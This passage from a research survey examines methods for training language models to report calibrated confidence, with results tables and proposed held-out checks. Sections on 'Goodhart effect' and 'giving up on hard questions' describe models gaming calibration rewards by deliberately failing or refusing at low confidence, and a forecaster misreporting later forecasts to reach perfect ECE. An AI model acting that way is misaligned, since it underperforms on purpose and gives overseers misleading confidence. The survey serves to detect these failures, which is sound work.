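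Much of the accuracy gap that Ma and colleagues report between RLCR and the correctness-only model on Qwen3-8B comes from a difference in prompts. RLCR is always prompted for a confidence as well as an answer. The correctness-only model's accuracy was 60.4% when it was prompted only for an answer and 57.4% when it was also prompted for a confidence. When both models were prompted for a confidence, RLCR's deficit fell from 3.9 percentage points to 0.9. That remaining deficit came entirely from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have only 30 problems each. RLCR was more accurate on MATH-500 and both AMC sets.

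Fan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B are better evidence of a loss of accuracy, because they trained each version of that model three times. Accuracy varied between runs by about 0.01, less than the 0.024 gap in mathematics. The largest losses were again on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, as we would expect from RLCR's reward, which gives an honest model little extra reward for slightly raising a small chance of success. But their smaller models showed no loss, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points, although they trained each of those only once.

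In Wang and colleagues' experiment, RLCR raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 0.529 to 0.595 and made almost no difference on the 2025 and 2026 problems. Discarding groups in which every answer was wrong may have helped. In such a group, RLCR's reward depends only on how low the stated confidence is, and ordinary GRPO credits every token in the response. That can reinforce whatever reasoning came before a low number, including giving up. None of the three research teams tested this explanation, so the safest reading is that the loss of accuracy depends on the training setup and isn't inherent to training for calibration.

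### Training confidence by direct gradient

All of these methods have the model write a number and then reward it. Fan and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The first is that randomness in the number has a cost:

expected squared error = (mean report − target)² + variance of the reports

If the target is 0.7, a model that writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half loses 0.04 more than one that always writes 0.7. The reward also gives little guidance. If a report of 0.9 gets a poor score, the score doesn't show whether 0.8 or 0.3 would have been better, so the model has to try other numbers.

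Their method, CREDO, never samples the number. After its answer, the model writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, followed by a slot for one of two reserved tokens, H for high and L for low. The confidence is the probability of H as a share of the two:

c = P(H) ÷ (P(H) + P(L))

This is a form of token-probability confidence, but training ties it to correctness instead of to the likelihood of the text. Since c is a smooth function of the model's weights, the training program can calculate a small weight change that reduces the squared error (c − target)² and apply it directly. Training the confidence value therefore doesn't require GRPO's division or depend on sampling a rare report by chance. GRPO still trains the answer and the analysis.

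CREDO also uses the confidence c to improve accuracy. It gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs from c by more than the group average, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 9,500 DeepScaleR mathematics problems and, separately, on 9,500 DeepCoder programming problems. The table gives averages over three runs, with each model tested on the kind of problem it was trained on. The other methods use stated confidence.

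| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Code: accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.706 | 0.199 | 0.204 | 0.775 | 0.581 | 0.182 | 0.205 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 0.682 | 0.159 | 0.171 | 0.831 | 0.553 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 0.722 | 0.217 | 0.198 | 0.848 | 0.576 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 0.752 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.933 | 0.600 | 0.064 | 0.127 | 0.850 |

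CREDO had the best average in every column. Its lead was large in mathematics, where its Brier score was half RLCR's. On code, its ECE was no better than RLCR's once we allow for variation between runs. DCPO's ECE in mathematics was worse than RLCR's. Ma and colleagues found the opposite, so the ranking of those two methods also seems to depend on the setup.

To find out what produced the improvement, Fan and colleagues changed how the model expressed its confidence and how they trained it. Each result comes from a single run.

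| Version | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Code: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CREDO | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.052 | 0.869 |
| Two tokens, trained through the reward only | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.187 | 0.818 |
| Average over written digits, trained by direct gradient | 0.251 | 0.671 | 0.180 | 0.724 |
| Correctness-only RL with a separate predictor | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.125 | 0.832 |

Without the direct gradient, the two-token confidence was badly calibrated. But a direct gradient wasn't sufficient, because the version that computed confidence from the probabilities of written digits was calibrated about as badly. In the last row, a small additional output layer learned to predict whether each answer was right, without influencing how the model answered. Its calibration came close to CREDO's in mathematics, so a developer who wants only reliable confidence there could get most of the benefit without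 changing how the model learns to answer. CREDO's extra accuracy seems to depend on the weighting of surprising responses. Without that weighting, accuracy fell from 0.753 to 0.721 in mathematics and from 0.614 to 0.572 on code.

CREDO still has a small built-in bias, because it borrows DCPO's mixed target. Squared error is proper, but it makes the model match the target, not the outcome alone. Fan and colleagues prove that with groups of eight the best value of c is

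0.5625 × chance that this response is right + 0.4375 × success rate on the question

If the model solves a question half the time but this particular response has a 90% chance of being right, the best confidence to report is 0.725 rather than 0.9. This biased target is used because it is less noisy. Using the response's own outcome instead improved ECE on code but worsened accuracy and the Brier score in both domains.

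The direct gradient can also be weak for a model that starts out nearly certain, because it contains the factor c(1 − c). If the target is 0, the gradient on the difference between the two tokens' logits has size 0.25 at c = 0.5 but only 0.02 at c = 0.99. The log score would avoid this because the size of its gradient is the gap between c and the target, which is 0.99 in the second case.

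## Trained confidence on unfamiliar questions

Developers train models to state their confidence on a few kinds of question, but users ask many other kinds. If a model learned to state its confidence on mathematics problems, its confidence on medical questions might be better than it would have been without that training, but still not good enough to act on. In most experiments so far, calibration training has helped on new tasks, but the remaining error has been large.

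Older work gives reasons to expect this. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on data increasingly unlike their training data, such as images with more and more blur. Calibration deteriorated as the difference grew, even for models that were well calibrated on familiar data. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) found somewhat better results. GPT-3, fine-tuned to state its confidence on some kinds of arithmetic, stayed moderately well calibrated on others, though these were still similar to the training tasks.

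### RLCR outside HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained Qwen2.5-7B models on six other question sets, covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. Unlike HotpotQA, these sets don't supply passages to read. The table gives averages over the six. The separate predictor is a second Qwen2.5-7B, which judges the correctness-only model's answers. The other rows use the models' stated confidence.

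| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 0.539 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate predictor | 0.539 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.562 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On unfamiliar questions, RLCR roughly halved the untrained model's ECE, whereas correctness-only RL increased it. RLCR distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well as on HotpotQA (AUROC 0.69), but its calibration did not carry over well, since its ECE was higher than the 0.03 on HotpotQA.

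An ECE of 0.21 is large. Someone who knew only the model's accuracy on each of the six sets, and gave that accuracy as the confidence for every answer in the set, would get an average Brier score of 0.17, which is better than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR clearly beats this method only on TriviaQA.

The results for the individual sets show what went wrong.

| Question set | RLCR accuracy | ECE, untrained | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, RLCR |
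|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.913 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.608 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 0.454 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | 0.415 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

On CommonsenseQA the RLCR model must have been mostly underconfident, because overconfidence can add at most 0.087 to ECE, the share of answers that were wrong. On SimpleQA it must have been mostly overconfident, because underconfidence can add at most 0.121, the share that were right. If nearly all the error on each set was in the main direction, the model's mean confidence was about 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and 0.46 on SimpleQA, a gap of only about 15 percentage points, compared with a 79-point gap in accuracy.

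Those two confidence levels are close to the model's accuracy on HotpotQA, which was 0.62 when it had all the passages it needed and 0.44 on the training mix, where many passages were missing. The model seems to have learned a range of confidence that suited HotpotQA and kept to it elsewhere. This hurt calibration on CommonsenseQA, because the untrained model was already calibrated there. The correctness-only model also had a low ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, but Damani and colleagues consider this a coincidence. That model stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset, and CommonsenseQA happened to be easy.

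Other models and training data gave similar results. After HotpotQA training, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.20 on the six sets with RLCR and 0.48 without it. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with RLCR on Big-Math instead, had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60 on five sets outside mathematics, compared with 0.45 and 0.53 for the untrained model. Qwen3-8B is a partial exception, because its ECE with RLCR was lower on the six unfamiliar sets (0.17) than on HotpotQA (0.23). Unfamiliar questions therefore don't always make calibration worse. An overconfident model can look better calibrated just because the new questions are easier.

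In one of the Big-Math experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the model before RLCR on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had analyzed what might be wrong. On the five unfamiliar sets, calibration improved, with ECE falling to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 0.509 to 0.438. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt to prevent this, accuracy rose to 0.498 and ECE rose to 0.21.

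#### Why RLCR transfers better than a separate predictor

The separate predictor was nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA, but its AUROC fell from 0.66 there to 0.58 on the six other datasets, while RLCR's barely changed. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may benefit from reasoning about uncertainty, using the same internal representations for answers and confidence, or having to keep adjusting confidence as answers improve during training.

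Reasoning about uncertainty explains only a small part of RLCR's advantage. The RLCR model's ECE on the six sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26 when it was told to skip its uncertainty analysis, while the correctness-only model still had an ECE of 0.39 when it was told to write one.

Using one model for both answers and confidence isn't enough either. After further training that rewarded only its analysis and stated confidence, the correctness-only model had an AUROC of 0.57 on the six sets, no better than the separate predictor. Joint training of answers and confidence is therefore the most likely explanation, although the correctness-only model may just have been a poor starting point.

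### Confidence in rival answers

If a question has one right answer, a coherent forecaster's probabilities for the different answers can't total more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they tended to exceed 1, though by much less than those of the model trained only for correctness. The RLCR model would therefore give substantial confidence to contradictory answers in different responses to the same question.

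A model can be calibrated even if its confidence in different answers to the same question adds up to more than 1. Suppose it answers a question 16 times, giving the right answer eight times and each of two wrong answers four times, always with 50% confidence. Half of its responses are right, so it is calibrated, but its confidence in the three answers adds up to 1.5. The high total instead reflects the model's failure to distinguish between its competing answers.

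### From trivia to medicine and common sense

Rewarding Doubt, the method that rewards stated confidence with a log score, shows a similar split between calibration and discrimination. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, then tested the model on CommonsenseQA and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In training, the model gave its answer first and then a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the reward applied only to the confidence score.

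| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | None | 0.631 | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| TriviaQA | Rewarding Doubt | 0.631 | 0.023 | 0.859 |
| CommonsenseQA | None | 0.686 | 0.282 | 0.543 |
| CommonsenseQA | Rewarding Doubt | 0.716 | 0.293 | 0.639 |
| MedQA | None | 0.507 | 0.448 | 0.508 |
| MedQA | Rewarding Doubt | 0.516 | 0.115 | 0.665 |

The method transferred well to medicine. On CommonsenseQA it improved discrimination but not calibration, and the trained model was probably underconfident there, as the RLCR model was. The trained model's ECE was 0.293, slightly above its error rate of 0.284. Overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the error rate, and could bring it close only if the model gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%.

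Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested transfer to QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers. The untrained model's ECE was 0.532. Training on single-answer questions lowered it to 0.178, and training on multiple-answer questions to 0.106.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also report transfer in *ConfTuner*, a method that fine-tunes a model directly on the Brier score of its confidence tokens. After training on HotpotQA, their models were on average better calibrated on other question sets, such as TriviaQA and GSM8K. The tests in both papers change the subject and sometimes the format, but they use only short questions with answers that a program can check. These results are therefore weak evidence about calibration in legal advice or long research reports.

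### From mathematics to general knowledge

Wang and colleagues compared five methods of calibration training on Qwen3-8B, all using mathematics problems from DeepScaleR. They then tested stated confidence on eight general benchmarks, mostly factual questions with some reading comprehension and reasoning puzzles.

Besides RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and DCPO, they included CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before it answers, and C3RL, whose reward uses a reference accuracy. They also tried each method after CalibSFT, their supervised fine-tuning stage, which trains the model on confidence targets spread across the whole scale.

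| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general | ECE, general, with CalibSFT | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general | AUROC, general, with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.255 | 0.719 | 0.657 | 0.612 |
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.515 | not given | 0.732 | 0.642 | not given |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.182 | 0.824 | 0.694 | 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.699 | 0.739 |
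| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.241 | 0.189 | 0.807 | 0.668 | 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 | 0.173 | 0.782 | 0.681 | 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.480 | 0.174 | 0.684 | 0.622 | 0.630 |

Without CalibSFT, four of the five methods had a lower ECE on general questions than the untrained model. The fifth, C3RL, was slightly worse than the untrained model in both ECE and AUROC. With CalibSFT, all five reached an ECE between 0.17 and 0.19. That is a large improvement, but confidence and accuracy still typically differed by almost 20 percentage points.

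Calibration on mathematics was a poor guide to calibration elsewhere. DCPO had the lowest ECE on mathematics and the second highest on general questions. Rewarding Doubt and CoCA did worse than DCPO and RLCR on mathematics but better on general questions. A developer choosing among these four methods by ECE on mathematics would have picked DCPO, which transferred worst.

Almost all of RLCR's calibration error on the general benchmarks was overconfidence (0.310 out of 0.312). The overconfidence was worst on factual questions that the model usually got wrong. On WebQuestions, the RLCR model was right 25% of the time and had an ECE of 0.561, which implies a mean confidence of about 0.81. The grading may have contributed, because WebQuestions answers count as right only if they match the reference exactly. On MuSiQue, where the model was right 48% of the time, its ECE was 0.154.

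#### Lower calibration error with worse discrimination

CalibSFT alone cut ECE on the general benchmarks from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model's confidence therefore became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones on general questions, although AUROC had risen on mathematics.

PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things, shows how this can happen. The model got about 21% of them right both before and after CalibSFT. ECE fell from 0.641 to 0.257. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, mean confidence fell from about 0.85 to about 0.47. Lowering confidence on every answer reduces ECE on any set where a model is usually wrong. But AUROC on PopQA also fell, from 0.749 to 0.643, so the new confidence levels were less useful for deciding which answers to check. AUROC fell on seven of the eight benchmarks and rose only on the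 reasoning puzzles, which are arguably the most like mathematics.

The format of the confidence report can also lower calibration error without better separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trained one version of RLCR to report "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, which they counted as 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. On general questions, this version had a lower ECE than one that reported probabilities to two decimal places (0.241 against 0.328), but also a lower AUROC (0.642 against 0.687). The three-word scale limited overconfidence mainly because confidence could not exceed 0.75.

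A model can also be well calibrated but poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On DROP, a reading comprehension set, the DCPO model was right 83% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.593. The CalibSFT model had a higher ECE, 0.136, but also a higher AUROC, 0.759. The CalibSFT model is the better choice for anyone who can measure accuracy on a sample of such questions, because relabelling confidence scores can repair its calibration but can't improve the DCPO model's discrimination.

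### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

These results raise the question of what signal a model learns to use. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of generated arithmetic problems. Training and test questions covered different topics. In medicine, for example, ophthalmology, physiology and skin appeared only in the test questions.

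Before each model answered a question, a linear probe used a weighted sum of the model's internal activations to produce a prediction between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the probe and a small set of added weights to reduce the squared difference between this prediction and the probability that the original model gave to the correct option.

On test questions, the correlation between trained confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04. Some of this improvement may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of written text.

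#### Accuracy tracking and consistency tracking

Yax and colleagues then asked whether trained confidence was following accuracy itself or output consistency, which they calculate from the probabilities of the options:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities ÷ log of the number of options)

It is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts everything on one option, right or wrong.

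On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On average across the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

The researchers attribute this to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training questions included harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction. The training data had nothing that similar to the medical and academic test topics. When models trained on arithmetic had to predict their accuracy on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

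They also measured how similar each question's text was to its 100 nearest training questions. Confidence was closer to accuracy on similar questions and closer to consistency on dissimilar ones (a correlation of 0.49 with distance). This relationship may be largely due to arithmetic questions. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence mostly stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07.

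#### Questions the model always gets wrong

Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy, because a model that has learned an answer will usually give it every time. It fails when the model repeats a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.94 and each of the others 0.02. Its consistency is 0.79. Its accuracy is 0.94 if the favored option is right and 0.02 if it is wrong. A predictor that uses only consistency will give the same confidence in both cases.

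Yax and colleagues found this error in practice. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was about right when the model usually chose the correct option, but far too high on many questions where it nearly always chose the same wrong one. The confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even though the model's accuracy on many questions was lower.

This could also explain why calibration is harder to transfer than discrimination. Suppose that in training, the option the model favors this strongly is right 80% of the time. The best prediction for such questions is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.76. If the favored option is right only 40% of the time in a new subject, average accuracy falls to about 0.39, but the prediction is still 0.76. Consistent answers may still be right more often than inconsistent ones in the new subject, so AUROC can stay fairly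 high even though confidence on these questions exceeds accuracy by 37 percentage points.

#### Consistency comes first in training

On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. Early on, confidence followed consistency more than accuracy, even on the training questions. With further training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test questions. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions, which doesn't help with new ones. On arithmetic, confidence began to track accuracy almost immediately, and it did so on the test questions too.

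Consistency tracking was just as strong with a probe in the middle of the network as with one at the end, while accuracy tracking on arithmetic largely disappeared. Information about consistency is therefore present well before the model produces its output. This helps rule out a trivial explanation, that the probe at the end might be picking up consistency from the final output probabilities, where it is easy to calculate.

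#### How far the finding extends to stated confidence

The experiment differs from RLCR in several ways. The models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and they predicted their accuracy before answering, so they had no solution to check. By contrast, a model that finds a contradiction in its own proof has evidence beyond consistency. The added weights also left the network unable to answer questions, so the trained predictor was in effect a separate model. The main results are correlations, which don't show whether confidence is too high or too low overall.

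Damani and colleagues found that RLCR transferred better than their separate predictor, which suggests that some of these differences matter. Still, their RLCR model had its lowest AUROCs on graduate-level science and obscure facts, where a small model probably holds many wrong beliefs. Yax and colleagues argue that a false belief held as firmly as a true one may produce the same internal signal. If so, rewarding honest confidence could not teach a model to recognize such mistakes in a subject it hasn't trained on.

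### Goodhart effect or failure to generalize?

Most of this evidence points to an ordinary failure to generalize, although a model that is calibrated on its training questions and miscalibrated on others may look like an example of Goodhart's law. When the questions change, the model's confidence doesn't adjust correctly. A Goodhart effect can occur even if the questions stay the same, because training changes the model until a good score no longer indicates what it used to.

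Confidence predictors that can't influence the answers are also less calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the activations of a model they had trained only for correctness. The probe's ECE was 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on the six other datasets. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested a similar probe, which had an ECE of 0.019 on TriviaQA and 0.482 on CommonsenseQA. A probe can't make a model give up on a question or choose an easier answer, so reward hacking can't explain these errors.

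Damani and colleagues also found little difference when they replaced RLCR's Brier score with a log score. ECE on the six unfamiliar sets stayed at 0.21, and AUROC went from 0.68 to 0.67. If the model had been exploiting a flaw in the Brier score, we would expect the log score to produce different errors.

Calibration on new questions was usually better after training than before, whereas the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure does harm, would also require it to be worse. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR raised ECE from 0.00 to 0.30 but improved AUROC from 0.62 to 0.73. The model's confidence there appears to be informative but scaled for harder questions, which doesn't suggest that the model learned to game its score.

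The evidence for a Goodhart effect is stronger on familiar questions. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, ECE on these questions improved while AUROC fell. A change of subject can't explain that decline, but the causal form of Goodhart's law could. This evidence is also mixed, because four of the five methods had higher AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks after training than before.

Testing saved versions of a model throughout training, on new questions from both the training subject and other subjects, would give a clearer answer. If results on other subjects improve and then level off at a higher error than on the training subject, the model has failed to generalize. If they get worse while results on new questions from the training subject keep improving, the model is becoming too specialized, and stopping earlier or training on more varied questions should help. If the reward keeps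 rising while calibration or discrimination gets worse on new questions from the training subject, the reward no longer reflects what it was meant to improve, and more varied questions may not fix it. Most published comparisons can't distinguish these cases because they test only the finished model.

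## Held-out checks that can detect the breakdown

To tell these cases apart, a developer has to test the model on questions it hasn't trained on. The failures that show up depend on how the developer picks those questions and what they measure besides ECE.

### Splits by topic, difficulty and date

The usual check sets aside a random tenth of the training collection. This needs no extra data and detects a model that has only memorized individual questions. But if the collection has 40 problems about one kind of integral, about 36 end up in training and four in the test. The model can learn how often it solves such problems and report that rate as its confidence, which will look like good calibration on the four test problems. Yax and colleagues call this "implicit contamination". They compare it to knowing which movies a person likes, which may tell you nothing about the food they like.

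A split by topic puts all the questions on a topic in either the training set or the test set. It needs topic labels, and it reveals confidence that the model has learned subject by subject. Yax and colleagues chose their topics so that accuracy was similar in training and test, because otherwise a change in calibration might only reflect harder questions. Such a split can still be too easy a test if the topics are closely related, as they were in the arithmetic data. Yax and colleagues also sorted the test questions by their distance from the training data, which shows whether calibration gets worse as that distance grows.

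A split by difficulty tests whether the model keeps to the range of confidence it learned in training when questions are easier or harder. The developer estimates each question's difficulty by sampling several answers from the starting model, then trains on questions of medium difficulty and tests on easier and harder ones. The starting model's scores should come from a second batch of samples, because some questions will have landed in the "easy" group by luck. Calibration can differ widely between test sets even within one subject. After Wang and colleagues trained Gemma4-E2B with RLCR on mathematics, the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.08 on MATH-500, 0.18 on OlympiadBench and 0.30 on MinervaMath. An average over the three would have hidden this variation. A difficulty split within mathematics doesn't test calibration in medicine, so it complements a topic split.

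A split by date uses questions whose answers appeared only after the model's training data ends. It reveals leaked answers, which raise accuracy and make high confidence look justified. The split needs reliable dates. Newer questions may also be harder or cover different topics, so the developer should match old and new questions by difficulty and topic.

Forecasting questions that resolve after training are the strictest held-out check, because nobody knew the answers when training ended. Their main drawback is the wait for outcomes. The questions should cover many unrelated events, since fifty questions about one election are closer to one observation than to fifty. The developer should also record every forecast before the first outcome is known. Gokul and colleagues show that a forecaster that sees outcomes along the way can reach an ECE of zero by misreporting its forecasts for later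 events, and a model with web search could see early outcomes too. A model can be calibrated about elections and overconfident about its own proofs, so a good result may not hold for other tasks.

### Checks on the confidence itself

A developer who has right-or-wrong labels and one confidence per answer can calculate ECE, AUROC and the Brier score without collecting more data. It is useful to calculate them together because a model that reports the same confidence for every answer can have a perfect ECE but an AUROC of 0.5. All three can still mislead when the developer pools several subjects, since underconfidence in one subject can cancel overconfidence in another at the same stated confidence. Calculating them for each subject as well can reveal these errors.

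The overconfidence error that Ma and colleagues report needs no further data either:

overconfidence error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (mean confidence − accuracy), over groups where this difference is positive

Subtracting the overconfidence error from ECE gives the underconfidence error, so the two figures together show the direction of the miscalibration. On its own, overconfidence error misses underconfidence completely, so a model that always reports 0 gets a perfect score. Like ECE, it can also fall just because accuracy rises. Mean confidence on wrong answers is a useful addition because, for a model that always reports 0.9, it stays at 0.9 even if accuracy rises.

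Counting the distinct confidence values a model reports doesn't require an answer key. If nearly every answer has the same value, the model can't be separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Many distinct values don't show that it is, because a model that picks numbers at random would also use many. A narrow range can be correct if the questions are all about equally hard.

#### Does confidence fall when the task gets harder?

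A developer with two or more labelled test sets of different difficulty can compare how much accuracy and mean confidence change between them. Wang and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B after RLCR training on DeepScaleR. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its mean stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. With drops of this size, a model calibrated at 90% on the easier set would be overconfident on the harder set by 26 percentage points if the drops are relative, or by 29 if they are in percentage points.

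Dividing the fall in confidence by the fall in accuracy gives a slope of about 0.25 here, whereas a calibrated model would have a slope of 1. Based on the mean confidences estimated earlier, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had a slope of roughly 0.2 between CommonsenseQA and SimpleQA.

Wang and colleagues summarize the same relationship with a correlation. Across eight mathematics sets, the correlation between RLCR's mean confidence and its accuracy was 0.77, or 0.96 when CalibSFT came first. Across eight general sets, it was 0.51, or 0.73 with CalibSFT. The slope is a better check because the correlation would be 1 even if confidence fell exactly a quarter as much as accuracy on every set. Correlations over eight points are also very noisy, and any below about 0.71 are not significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

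Neither figure measures how well the model judges individual answers. A model that recognizes the type of question and reports its average accuracy for that type would have a slope of 1, even if it couldn't identify any of its mistakes.

### Checks aimed at particular failures

#### Giving up on hard questions

Calibration measures can't detect confidence reward hacking, since a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. To detect it, developers can compare the model's accuracy and refusals with those of a model trained on correctness alone, separately for easy, medium and hard questions. This requires a second training run, which many developers will already have done.

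Giving up should lower accuracy most on hard questions. But a general loss of ability also lowers accuracy proportionally more on hard questions. One fairer scale is the odds of being right, or right answers divided by wrong ones. The table uses both scales to compare Tan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with correctness-only RL on the same data.

| Reward and data | Fall in accuracy: easy | medium | hard | Fall in odds: easy | medium | hard |
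|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with k = 2, HotpotQA-Modified | 16% | 45% | 54% | 33% | 59% | 60% |
| Outcome plus log score, BigMath | 2% | 7% | 15% | 26% | 25% | 21% |
| Equal-weight thresholds, DeepMath | 38% | 43% | 30% | 56% | 55% | 43% |

The first row looks like selective giving up, whether measured by accuracy or by odds. In the second row, the accuracy columns suggest the same thing, but the odds fell by about a quarter at every level, which a general loss of ability would explain just as well. The third reward gives no incentive to fail on purpose, and its damage is not concentrated on hard questions.

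Refusals should be counted separately, because "Unknown" may be the best response to a question without enough evidence. Refusals and near-zero confidence are most suspicious on questions that the model trained only for correctness usually gets right. Comparing the two models can't detect a fault they share, such as overconfidence that is a side effect of reinforcement learning.

#### Questions the model always gets wrong

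If a model's confidence tracks only the consistency of its answers, it will be as high for a mistake the model makes every time as for a correct answer it gives every time. To test for this, a developer can sample perhaps 16 answers per question and keep the questions on which at least 15 agree.

High confidence in a wrong answer from this group can still be calibrated. If 80% of such unanimous answers are right and the model can't tell which, then 0.8 is the calibrated report for all of them, including the wrong ones. A better test than counting confident errors is to measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers within the unanimous group, using AUROC. If the AUROC is near 0.5, the model's confidence contains no information beyond consistency, and no confidence filter will catch its errors of this kind. The test requires an answer key and many samples, and it misses errors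 on questions where the model's answers vary.

#### Confidence in rival answers

Adding up the model's average stated confidence in each distinct answer across the same samples gives a check that needs no answer key. When only one answer can be right, a total well above 1 is a warning sign. More samples tend to turn up more distinct answers and raise the total, so comparisons between models should use the same number of samples. A low total doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated, because the model can put 0.95 on one wrong answer and nothing on the rest.

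Damani and colleagues also fixed the answer and resampled only the written analysis that follows it. For their HotpotQA-trained RLCR model, the stated confidence usually changed little from one analysis to the next. A large spread would be a bad sign because the confidence would depend on chance wording. But this check can't establish calibration, since a model that always reports 0.9 would have no spread.

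#### A measure that training did not target

If training targeted stated confidence, the developer can also record token probabilities or agreement among samples, and compare the AUROC of that untrained measure with that of stated confidence. If the untrained measure separates correct from incorrect answers better, the model has information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. If both get worse during training, the model may be losing that information.

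The results of Damani and colleagues show why one such comparison isn't enough. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's answer probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR's stated confidence. On the six unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's stated confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.68 compared with 0.60. For models trained on Big-Math, answer probabilities were barely better than chance even on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.52.

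An untrained measure of confidence isn't fully independent of the trained one, because both come from the same weights. Wang and colleagues found that CalibSFT, which trains stated confidence, also improved calibration when they measured confidence from token probabilities or from votes among samples. An untrained measure is also likely to miss false beliefs that the model holds firmly.

### How many answers a check needs

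Suppose a model is right on 85% of the answers it marks "90%". If it were really calibrated, its accuracy on n such answers would vary by chance with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ n)

With 400 answers, the standard error is 0.015, so the gap of 0.05 is 3.3 standard errors. A calibrated model would show a gap at least that large less than once in a thousand tests. With 50 answers, the standard error is 0.042 and the same gap is about 1.2 standard errors, which a calibrated model would match or exceed about a quarter of the time.

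To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between confidence and accuracy at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 315 answers at a single confidence level, such as those marked "90%". Detecting a 2-point gap at that level takes about 1,850. If the developer tests ten confidence levels separately, a calibrated model has a 40% chance of failing at least one, so each level needs a stricter threshold of about 2.8 standard errors instead of 2.

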